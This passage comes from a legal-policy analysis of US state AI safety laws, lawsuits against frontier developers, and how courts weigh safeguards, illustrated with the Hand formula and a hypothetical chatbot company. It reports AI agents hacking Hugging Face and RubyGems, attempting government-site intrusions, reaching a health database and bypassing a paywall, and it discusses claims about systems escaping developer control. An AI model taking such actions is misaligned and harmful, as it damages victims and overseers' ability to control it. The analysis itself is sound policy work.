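Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, although safety staff can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, 400 times the UCL's, yet California's suit against OpenAI does not include a direct claim under SB 53. The state may not yet have found a specific commitment that OpenAI broke. The damage to Hugging Face was also far less than $1 billion, and the models involved may have been below the law's computing threshold.

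Complying with the Act gives a developer no immunity. The Act's duties apply in addition to those under other laws, so a company that follows its framework exactly can still face claims for negligence, public nuisance or deception. It could cite its compliance as evidence of care, but ordinary tort law would determine how much weight that evidence carries.

### New York drops its bar on release

New York's legislature at first went further than California's. In June 2025 it passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, only after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's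 *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The amended Act, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, drops the bar on release. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amendments replace much of the original text with California's. A New York court will therefore decide whether a developer followed its own framework, not whether it should have released the model.

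Hochul had a point, since an engineer can learn very little from the phrase "unreasonable risk". But negligence law depends on equally vague words, and courts have made them more specific case by case. The amended Act is not much more specific about safety, because it leaves developers to decide what their frameworks should contain.

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Polk says large developers must then implement, publish and follow their frameworks. The computing and revenue thresholds match California's, but the deadline for reporting an incident is much shorter, at 72 hours.

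New York's original RAISE bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the new cap at $1 million per violation. The agreement Hochul announced in December 2025 allowed up to $3 million for repeat violations. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists penalties among the remaining differences between New York's law and California's.

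The most important difference may be that the New York Department of Financial Services has broad power under the Act to make and enforce rules. It could use that power to require some of the specific safety measures that the legislature left out. Whether it does will depend on how far a court lets it go beyond a statute about transparency.

### Texas and the NIST defence

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) took effect on the same day as SB 53. It applies to AI systems of any size and prohibits a short list of uses. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* calls this approach a "middle path", with few prohibited harms, several defences and a chance for companies to correct mistakes.

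The prohibitions mostly depend on intent. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) bars anyone from developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime. The states suing OpenAI mainly allege that it was careless, reckless or dishonest, which would not be enough to establish a violation.

Before suing a developer for breaking the Act, the attorney general must send a written notice and wait 60 days. The attorney general cannot sue if the developer corrects the violation, documents the correction and changes its policies to prevent another. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the developer could have corrected, and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it could not.

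TRAIGA also creates a presumption that a person used "reasonable care as required under this chapter", which the state can rebut with evidence. The presumption is less valuable to developers than it sounds, because the prohibitions concern intent and do not require reasonable care. It is probably left over from an earlier draft that required it.

The best-known defence involves a risk management framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA Key Provisions of Texas New Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* lists substantial compliance with this framework as a separate defence. The statute is narrower. It protects a defendant that *discovers* a violation through feedback, testing, following state guidelines or an internal review, and compliance with a recognised framework matters only for the internal review. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's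 *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* gives the same reading. A company that follows NIST's framework but never discovers a violation gets no protection from this defence.

In another respect the defence is surprisingly generous, because it does not expressly require the company to fix the violations it finds. On a literal reading, a developer could learn from red-teaming that its chatbot breaks the Act, do nothing and escape liability. A court would probably try to avoid that result, perhaps by treating the decision to carry on as a new, intentional violation.

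Ken Paxton avoided all of these protections by suing OpenAI under other laws, because TRAIGA's defences apply only to suits brought under it. He would also have had trouble using TRAIGA over an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, because the act does not allow civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed.

### Colorado's abandoned presumption and Utah's chatbot defence

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, such as software rejecting older job applicants because of their age. If a developer met the Act's documentation and disclosure requirements, a court would have presumed it had taken reasonable care. This presumption would have applied only in cases under the Act, and the state could have rebutted it.

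No court ever applied the presumption. On 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the Colorado AI Act was due to take effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a law to replace it. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care (Morrison Foerster, 2026) and, with it, the presumption. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

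The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) mainly requires notices, records and an opportunity for human review when software influences important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing. The law expressly preserves consumer protection and product liability claims, and complying with it is no defence under any other law. Until 2030, companies get 60 days to cure a violation if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible, but the attorney general can refuse this period to a company that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

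Utah has the most demanding safe harbour of the three. Its 2025 law covers mental health chatbots, which it defines as chatbots that hold conversations like those between a patient and a therapist, if the company presents them as able to help with mental health or a reasonable person would believe that they can.

AGORA's *Utah HB 452 (Artificial Intelligence Amendments 2025)* (2025) sets out the conditions for the defence. The company must write a safety policy, file it with the state, document how it developed the chatbot and show that it complied with the whole policy at the time of the alleged violation. The policy must explain how the company involves licensed therapists, responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm and puts users' safety ahead of profit. It must also describe testing, before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure the chatbot poses no greater risk than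 a human therapist.

That is a real safety standard, though hard to measure. But the protection is very narrow, because the codified version in Counsel Stack's *Utah § 58-60-118* limits the defence to claims under two subsections of the state's professional licensing law. The defence could help a company accused of offering therapy without a licence, a claim similar to Pennsylvania's over chatbots that pose as doctors, but it would not help a company that advertised its chatbot deceptively.

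### What a developer gets for complying

| Statute | Status in early December 2026 | What compliance gives the developer | Effect on claims under older consumer law |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Evidence of reasonable care, not conclusive | None; never became law |
| California SB 53 | In force | No immunity or presumption | None; its duties add to existing ones |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | No immunity or presumption | Probably none, since it closely follows SB 53 |
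| Texas TRAIGA | In force | Immunity under TRAIGA for some violations that the company cures or discovers; a presumption of reasonable care that seems to do little | None; Texas sued OpenAI under other laws |
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | Repealed before it took effect | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | None; the presumption applied only under the Act |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | No defence under other laws; a chance to cure some violations | None; it preserves existing claims |
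| Utah HB 452 | In force | A full defence to certain licensing claims | None; the defence covers only licensing claims |

The last column matters most for the current suits. Legislatures have been willing to protect developers from duties created by new statutes, but not from the older laws that attorneys general are using. A developer that wanted certainty before a launch would need a statute that also protected it from claims under those older laws. Lawmakers would give up a lot by passing one, because consumer law is often the only way to act against a danger they did not foresee.

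### Models below the threshold

California and New York define a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it. Developers can estimate this amount before training starts, and small companies can easily tell that the law does not apply to them. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do. As training methods improve, developers can build an equally capable model with less computing.

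This weakness has become serious. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Outsiders had generally assumed much higher figures.

SB 53 counts later stages of training as well as the first, and so does Anthropic's figure, according to a clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there pointed out that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to exceed the threshold. If any do, Anthropic is still a frontier developer and still needs a framework, but the Act does not require that framework to cover its smaller models, or require Anthropic to report incidents involving them.

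So a company can be subject to SB 53 even if many of its best models are not. The Act also doesn't specify how to count the computing behind a small model trained on a larger one's answers. No provision expressly adds the larger model's computing to the smaller model's total, though it may have contributed a great deal to the smaller model's abilities.

IT之家 reports that McCandlish also said relying only on the 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the scope of regulation. If so, California's law for advanced models did not cover the most serious known loss of control, which would help to explain why the state sued under consumer and nuisance law. But McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic does not know how much computing other developers use. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the computing figures for the two models.

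Anthropic has urged lawmakers since June to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations. McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most developers because it trains its models more efficiently, which makes the proposal look less self-serving. On 30 November, before the new figures came out, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, warned that a 10²⁵ threshold could burden smaller developers and help better-funded laboratories (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He put leading models at around 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, but the gap is much smaller for most of Anthropic's models.

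A revenue test would answer much of Sacks' objection. California could lower the computing threshold tenfold and still exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from having to publish a framework. But a lower threshold would also become outdated eventually, and regulators would still have trouble checking whether developers had crossed it, because developers usually keep their computing figures secret.

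A statute could also define which companies it covers instead of which models. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a California bill that Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December. It would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past year and had trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Accountants can audit spending, and a company could not escape the law by training its models more efficiently. However, the bill would not cover a cheap but dangerous model from a small company.

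SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the law's definitions. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that they currently cannot.

### Do safe harbours reward paperwork?

Critics of safe harbours argue that they reward companies for producing documents rather than for making products safer. The Texas safe harbour is open to this criticism because it protects a company that "substantially complies" with NIST's framework or another recognised one. NIST's framework is voluntary guidance, with no minimum score and no inspections. Substantial compliance with it is a lenient standard, since a company could hold every recommended meeting and still release a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

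Colorado's new law gives a policy document even more effect. The law excludes a general-purpose chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for important decisions about people and its terms of use prohibit such decisions. An employer might still use the chatbot to rank job applicants, and the developer would have done little except add a clause to its terms, similar to the one OpenAI cited after Raine's death.

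Publication laws have a related problem, even though they offer no safe harbour. Under SB 53, a developer that promises six weeks of testing and does five has broken the law, while a competitor that promises "appropriate" testing can do one week and argue that it complied. Unless an official can reject a vague framework, the law gives careful companies a reason to make their own commitments vague.

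Supporters can reply that courts use records to find out what a company did. A developer that tested its model for six weeks should have the test results, the names of the testers and a list of the problems they found. Requiring those records makes it harder for a developer to invent a careful process after somebody has been hurt. Utah's defence works roughly this way, because the company has to prove that it followed its policy, not just that it had one.

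A safe harbour can also encourage companies to look for problems, because without one a red-team report may be used as evidence against them. Texas addresses this by protecting companies that find their own violations. The idea is sound, but the protection should depend on fixing the problem promptly, which the Texas defence does not expressly require.

According to Florida, GPT-4o had one week of testing by a team looking for catastrophic risks. That testing could hardly have shown that months of intimate conversation with a teenager were as safe as seeing a therapist. If Utah's conditions had applied, OpenAI would have had to do different tests or go without the defence. Under a rule like the one Greenberg Traurig describes, it might have qualified by showing that its general risk management followed NIST's guidance.

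The critics are therefore right about safe harbours that require only a recognised process, but their objection is weaker when the company must prove that it tested for the harm in question and acted on the results. Utah's law, however, requires a company to file its policy, but no official has to approve it. Nobody outside the company has to examine the tests until there is a lawsuit, which may be long after the public has started using the chatbot.

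## The case for outside approval or a halt

Florida wants somebody outside OpenAI to approve the company's safeguards before it develops another model. In a separate suit, four nonprofit groups have asked a California court to stop five companies from developing the most advanced models.

Either order would make much of the developers' defence irrelevant. OpenAI's sincerity matters little if no company should judge its own safeguards, and even less if nobody knows how to build reliable ones. Florida assumes that good safeguards are possible and that an outsider could recognise them. The nonprofits deny that any reliable method of controlling these systems exists, and if so, an outside expert would have no reliable safeguards to approve.

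### Florida's motion

Attorney General James Uthmeier filed for a temporary injunction on 28 September 2026, almost four months after Florida's original complaint. He wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without "third-party approved safety guardrails", according to Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026). Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the order would also bind Sam Altman. That would make it harder for him to continue the same work elsewhere.

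Uthmeier also wants changes to ChatGPT itself. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reports that the state has asked the court to:

- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT;
- stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent;
- stop it from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy;
- restrict the chatbot's human-like manner, including its use of "I";
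- stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged.

These requests differ in reach. An order not to misrepresent ChatGPT's safety would require little more than the law already does, and the ban on minors would apply only in Florida. But OpenAI doesn't build separate models for Floridians, so a ban on developing new models would affect everyone who uses its products.

Florida justifies that ban by citing incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Besides the Hugging Face attack, it cites an attack on the code-distribution service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an agent's access to an Australian portal for Medicare statistics. None of these incidents obviously injured anyone in Florida, so they are better evidence that OpenAI struggles to control its agents than that it has harmed the state's residents.

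Florida also cites the fear that AI could cause human extinction and argues that OpenAI's leaders agree that restraint is needed. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the state's lawyers wrote, alluding to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Uthmeier said in a video that Altman could join the motion if he meant what he had said about slowing down.

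The ship analogy leaves out the other companies. A company can want the government to slow the whole industry and still object to stopping alone, as OpenAI has. Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026) reports the spokesperson's further statement that OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models until it could add more safeguards. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to court records. Nobody has reported a written opposition from OpenAI, a hearing or a ruling.

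### Whether Florida can meet the test

A Florida judge normally grants a temporary injunction only if the party asking for it shows that it is substantially likely to win the case, that irreparable harm is likely without the order, that money or another remedy would not be adequate, and that the order would serve the public interest.

The state has an advantage in showing that the harm is irreparable and that money would not be an adequate remedy. Florida's appeal courts have often presumed the harm, and disregarded whether other remedies were available, when a government sues to enforce its general power to protect public health and safety. The judge can also excuse a state from posting a bond, which a private party would normally have to provide to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turned out to be wrong. If Florida won the injunction but lost at trial, OpenAI might get no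 compensation for months of lost work.

A bigger problem is that Florida may not win, and its chances vary by request. It could plausibly win an order about advertising, because it can prove what OpenAI promised and needs to show only that the promises were misleading. The ban on new models has much less to do with the June complaint, which concerns harm to ChatGPT's users and false statements about the product. Even if Florida proved all of that, a judge could reasonably ask why the remedy is to stop OpenAI from developing something else. The state's best answer is probably that the same executives, under the same commercial pressure, will decide whether the next model is safe.

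OpenAI's pause makes the order look less urgent, since the company has already stopped some of what Florida wants stopped. But OpenAI decides when the pause ends and whether the new safeguards are good enough, a judgement Florida wants to take away from it. Courts are generally wary of a defendant that changes its conduct during a lawsuit and remains free to change it back.

A temporary injunction is also supposed to preserve the existing state of affairs until trial. For OpenAI, that state is one in which it develops models, but Florida could argue that it is one in which the next model does not yet exist. A judge who accepts OpenAI's description would want unusually strong evidence before halting the company's main work.

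The eight states that sued in October have asked for a similar restriction, but without an outside approver. Tuoi Tre News reports that they want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. Researchers have no accepted way to verify that, so the condition might work as a ban.

### The nonprofits' suit

On 12 November, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They sued under the UCL, as California did four days later. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

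- using AI systems to improve AI systems, over and over (recursive self-improvement);
- developing AI that matches or far exceeds human intelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

No California statute prohibits building a superintelligence, so the nonprofits have to show that the companies are breaking some other law. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, because their models put people's health at risk and disrupt the use of computers and other property. This argument fits hacking fairly well, but it is harder to apply to research on a more capable model, where nearly all the alleged harm is in the future.

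This is a private lawsuit, although one of the nonprofits' lawyers, Matthew Platkin, used to be New Jersey's attorney general. The plaintiffs can't seek civil penalties and, like any private plaintiff under the UCL, they have to show that they lost money or property. They say they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. But money spent on the lawsuit itself doesn't count, so the nonprofits will need records of what else they did in response to each company.

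The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the Hugging Face attack and four smaller incidents, in which AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into the Australian health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. The Philadelphia and Georgia incidents involved Anthropic's models, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI. None of the five incidents involved Google, Meta or SpaceX. The nonprofits will need other evidence against those companies, as well as expert testimony to connect a false police report with a risk to humanity.

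The nonprofits draw much of that connection from the companies' own statements. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also quote Elon Musk on "civilization destruction" and cite a Google DeepMind paper that says human-level AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and might cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity".

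Florida mainly accuses OpenAI of calling a dangerous product safe. The nonprofits instead accuse the companies of telling the public about the danger and carrying on anyway, so a developer cannot answer their suit simply by being candid. Florida's motion uses both arguments, but the second can weaken the first, because the more often Altman has warned of catastrophe, the harder it is to show that he deceived the public about it. Florida can reply that a parent may have heard those warnings about future AI and still believed that today's ChatGPT was safe for a child.

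But a forecast about AI in general is not an admission about a particular model. Amodei's 25% presumably includes what governments, criminals and competitors might do. Some of the quotations also predate ChatGPT by at least seven years. Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, and Altman made his remark about the end of the world in 2015.

In a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Companies list remote dangers in such filings partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits, so the warning doesn't prove that a catastrophe is likely. It still matters because ordinary liability lets a company take a risk and pay for the damage afterwards, which works only if the company can pay. If Anthropic and its insurers could not, money would be an inadequate remedy, which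 is one of the main reasons courts grant injunctions.

The nonprofits overstate their case when they write that no industry has "the right to self-regulate" such dangerous products. American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, without government approval of each model, though regulators can order a recall. The comparison therefore supports mandatory standards more than a halt.

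### Can a court judge this?

A county judge has no staff who can test an advanced AI model. Florida's proposal partly solves that problem by leaving the technical judgement to a third party. The court would still have to decide who the third party is and what it must approve, or the order would be too vague to enforce. Without an agreed standard, two competent assessors could disagree about the same model, and the judge would have to choose between them.

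A halt would need less technical supervision, although the court would have to define which models count as the most advanced. The judge would first have to make a harder decision, weighing a possible catastrophe against the medical, scientific and economic benefits of better models, which is normally a legislature's job. California courts can refuse an injunction under the UCL if a case would draw them into complex policy questions that lawmakers or a specialist agency could settle better.

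The nonprofits can answer that lawmakers have not settled the question. Swenson notes that Congress has stopped short of regulating AI but may do so after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. A cautious judge could treat that as a reason to wait, though waiting is harmless only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime.

### Would the work move elsewhere?

Florida's proposed order would stop only OpenAI. Competitors could hire its researchers and take its customers, and Anthropic's incidents suggest that those competitors would not necessarily be safer. This is a serious objection to singling out OpenAI.

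The nonprofits sued five of the leading American developers together, which largely avoids the problem of halting one developer while its rivals continue. Their suit leaves out Amazon, Microsoft and every Chinese developer. Tuoi Tre News reports that the Trump administration has declined to pursue large-scale regulation for fear of harming the country's ability to compete with China. If Chinese developers carried on, a halt would delay the most dangerous models rather than prevent them. The value of that delay would depend largely on whether researchers used it to find better safeguards. OpenAI appears to hope for such safeguards during its own pause, since Walker and Lotz report that the company is also waiting for "alignment improvements".

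Developers could agree to slow down without a court order, but they might be sued for it. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports the claim that the four companies broke antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, by coordinating efforts to slow down. A developer that pauses alone avoids that risk but may lose customers. An order or a statute that bound all developers would solve both problems. Florida's line about the mast is therefore a better argument for restraining the industry than for restraining OpenAI alone.

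### The checks that developers are building

Developers can also reply that outsiders already examine their work. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

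OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Access and the right to publish are real concessions. An assessor inside OpenAI in May might have noticed that nobody was properly monitoring its agents, and a public report criticizing a safeguard would make it risky for a company to keep advertising it. But these concessions don't give METR the power to approve or reject a model, so if it concluded that one was unsafe, it would still have to persuade the developer to stop.

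Anthropic compares the METR staff to resident bank examiners. But bank examiners work for the government, and their agency can order a bank to change its practices. A bank cannot choose them or send them away, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement. An assessor that depends on a developer's goodwill for access has some reason to be lenient, even if nobody edits its conclusions. Under OpenAI's terms, the agreed scope may also exclude the part of the company where something goes wrong, and a report that OpenAI persuades an assessor to delay may appear after the model is on sale.

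The federal government is promoting another kind of check. Nvidia and the five developers that the nonprofits are suing have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). This carries out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September (law firm Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026), the day after Florida filed its motion.

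Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until then, an auditor may be able to check only whether a company does what it says it does. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law requires those audits, the auditors apply accounting rules that the companies did not write, and a federal board inspects the larger audit firms. The accord would need similar features for its audits to count as independent approval.

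A court could bring one of these arrangements closer to what Florida wants by ordering OpenAI not to resume training its most capable models until an assessor that OpenAI did not choose had confirmed in writing that specified safeguards worked. The assessor could then keep training paused, but OpenAI would have a reason to show it less. Even formal approval can depend too heavily on the company seeking it. US aviation regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed.

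Such an order would not satisfy the nonprofits, who describe advanced models as black boxes that their own developers do not understand. METR's embedded assessors, who have nearly an employee's access, may be best placed to test that claim. If they report that they cannot tell whether a model is under control, Florida's remedy would be unworkable and the case for a halt would be much stronger. Outside approval would look practical, and a halt would be harder to justify, if they regularly find failures that the developers can then fix.

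## How much a safeguard counts under each legal claim

Unless a court orders outside approval or a halt, judges and juries will have to assess developers' safeguards one claim at a time. Each claim has its own elements, the facts a plaintiff must prove, and a safeguard helps the developer only if it makes one of them harder to prove. A good filter can therefore defeat one claim and make almost no difference to another, even when both are based on the same conduct, as several of Florida's ten counts are.

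Larkfield, a hypothetical company, sells a chatbot and promises on its website to test every new model for a month before release. When a competitor announces a launch, Larkfield releases its next model after only a week of testing and moves the testers to another project. The model has a filter that stops 95% of dangerous requests. Users make a million such requests in the first year, so 50,000 get a dangerous answer. Some of those users are teenagers, and a few people come to serious harm.

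### Deception and fraud

To prove deception, a state must show that a statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. It does not have to show that the company was careless. Larkfield's promise of a month's testing was untrue for this model, and the filter does not change that.

Larkfield's best defence is that the promise made no difference to customers, because parents care whether dangerous answers get through, not how many weeks engineers spent looking for them. But the length of testing is one of the few facts about a chatbot's safety that a parent can easily understand, and Larkfield presumably advertised it because it expected customers to care.

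The filter would matter much more if the state relied on a different statement. Because the filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests, "Our filter blocks most dangerous requests" is true, but "Our chatbot never gives dangerous advice" would be false even if the filter blocked 99%. The state could also object to what Larkfield left out. The Florida Attorney General, for example, objects that OpenAI advertisements don't mention that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Larkfield could largely answer that objection by publishing the filter's failure rate beside its promise.

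Fraud is harder to prove. The state must ordinarily show that the company knew its statement was false or didn't care whether it was true, and that somebody relied on the statement and suffered a loss. If Larkfield intended to test for a month when it wrote the promise, the promise was not a lie, even though Larkfield later broke it. But if it left the promise on its website after the launch, it was telling new customers something its executives knew was false. The filter is relevant mainly to whether anyone suffered a loss, because a customer who never received a dangerous answer may not have.

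### Unfairness

A practice is unfair under the modern test if it causes substantial injury, consumers could not reasonably have avoided that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The Florida Attorney General pleads this test along with an older, looser one that covers practices that offend public policy and are "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious".

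A safeguard can affect all three parts of the modern test, but not equally. Larkfield's filter prevented 950,000 dangerous answers, which greatly reduced the injury. The court would still consider the remaining injury, and a few deaths are a substantial injury.

Whether people could have avoided the injury depends more on what they knew and could control than on the filter. A parent cannot inspect a filter, but can use a parental control that is easy to find. An adult who spends an evening trying to defeat the filter could have avoided the result, but a suicidal 14-year-old is much less able to avoid it.

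The benefits depend on how the court defines the practice. Defined broadly as selling a chatbot, it benefits millions of people, but defined narrowly as releasing a model three weeks early, it gives them only three weeks' use of something slightly better than the previous version. A state will prefer the narrow definition and a developer the broad one. The narrow definition seems fairer here, because the state is objecting to the short test and Larkfield could have sold the same chatbot three weeks later.

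To prove its claim of unconscionable practices, Florida must show both that customers had no meaningful choice and that the terms unreasonably favoured the company. Good safeguards could make the terms look fairer, but they would not give customers more choice.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

A plaintiff who claims negligence must prove that the defendant had a duty to take care, that it failed to do so, and that the failure caused damage. Safeguards matter mostly to whether the defendant failed to take care. The best-known test for this comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a Second Circuit case about a sunken barge.

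In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a pier in New York after a tug's crew had adjusted her lines. She drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her, and she sank. Her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. Hand had to decide whether it was careless to leave her unattended, and he wrote that the answer depended on three variables: the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Care is lacking if

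B < P × L

For Larkfield, the precaution is three more weeks of testing. Suppose that one in 5,000 dangerous answers leads to a serious injury, and that a court values each injury at $10 million. Suppose also that fixing a flaw in the filter would raise its success rate from 95% to 98%.

| First year after release | Flaw remains | Flaw repaired before release |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
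| Dangerous answers | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Serious injuries | 10 | 4 |
| Loss | $100 million | $40 million |

Repairing the flaw would save $60 million. If the extra testing had a 50% chance of finding it, the expected saving was $30 million. If a three-week delay would have cost Larkfield $24 million, that burden was smaller than the expected saving, so Larkfield was careless. If the chance of finding the flaw was only one in three, the expected saving falls to $20 million and the early release was reasonable.

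The cost of delaying release for longer testing must be compared with the $30 million in losses that the testing would have prevented on average, not with the full $100 million.

The calculation also assumes that testing ends at release. Larkfield could have released the model after a week, kept its testers working for three more weeks and repaired the flaw then. Continued testing would have saved about $28 million for little more than the testers' wages. If dangerous requests arrive evenly through the year, also delaying the launch would have saved only about another $1.7 million on average, far less than the delay would have cost. On these figures, Larkfield was justified in launching early but should have kept its testers on the model instead of reassigning them.

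This is a numerical version of OpenAI's argument for learning from release, and it works only if the developer can repair the model afterwards. A company that publishes a model as downloadable files cannot recall the copies, so for that company delaying the release is worth the full $30 million.

The size of the burden is also open to argument. Some of Larkfield's $24 million is probably business that a competitor would have won during the delay. Larkfield would lose that money, but the public would lose little, because customers would still have a chatbot. Hand did not say whether such a loss counts. If it does, competition gives each developer a reason to test less, so a court has good reason not to give the loss full weight.

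Real cases won't have numbers this neat, because nobody knows in advance how many dangerous answers will lead to an injury. Judges also usually ask jurors what a reasonable person would have done, rather than asking them to do the calculation. But the formula does identify the evidence that matters: how often the safeguard fails, how bad the results are, and what a better one would have cost. A company doesn't provide that evidence by saying only that it "takes safety seriously."

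Hand also noted that a loose barge is more dangerous at some places and times, such as in a crowded harbour or a storm. Likewise, a filter good enough for accounting software may be inadequate for a companion app that teenagers use at night. But the precautions required have limits. Hand wrote that the barge must not be the attendant's "prison", and the court required somebody aboard only during daylight working hours.

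The *Anna C* case also shows that a missing precaution matters only if it could have prevented the harm in question. The judges concluded that the attendant could not have stopped the barge from breaking loose, because the tug's crew would have ignored him. But he could have noticed the leak and called for help, and nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat with their pumps. His absence therefore reduced what the barge's owner could recover for the sinking, but not for the collision.

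Larkfield is liable only for injuries that more testing would have prevented, so a family would need evidence that the dangerous answer in its case got through because of the flaw that testing would have caught. Larkfield might also blame the user for the injury, but that defence does not depend on its safeguards.

### Industry custom and regulation

A developer will often say that its testing was normal for the industry. Judge Learned Hand considered that kind of argument in the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges in March 1928 when two of the barges sank in a gale. With working radios, the tugs would have received a weather warning in time to take shelter. But most tug owners did not supply radios, and only one company did so as a rule.

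Hand still held the tugs liable. Whitney, in *The T.J. Hooper*, quotes the key passage, where Hand accepts that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence but adds that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. "Courts must in the end say what is required," he wrote. Suitable radios were cheap and fairly reliable, and some tugs carried them, which counted against those that did not.

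Industry custom is therefore evidence of care but not proof. Larkfield's single week of testing looks bad if other developers test comparable models for a month. It looks better if they also test for a week, but a jury could still decide that the whole industry tests too briefly. If one developer introduces a cheap and effective age check, it can be harder for the others to justify not having one.

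This weakens OpenAI's complaint that every major lab has the same trouble controlling its agents. In a negligence case, that shared trouble would be some evidence that the problem is hard, but it would not excuse leaving out an available precaution, such as the monitoring that OpenAI did not use in the July tests.

The tugs did have radios on board, but the radios belonged to crew members, the owner did not supervise them, and they were not working. A court may likewise give no weight to a safeguard that nobody maintains.

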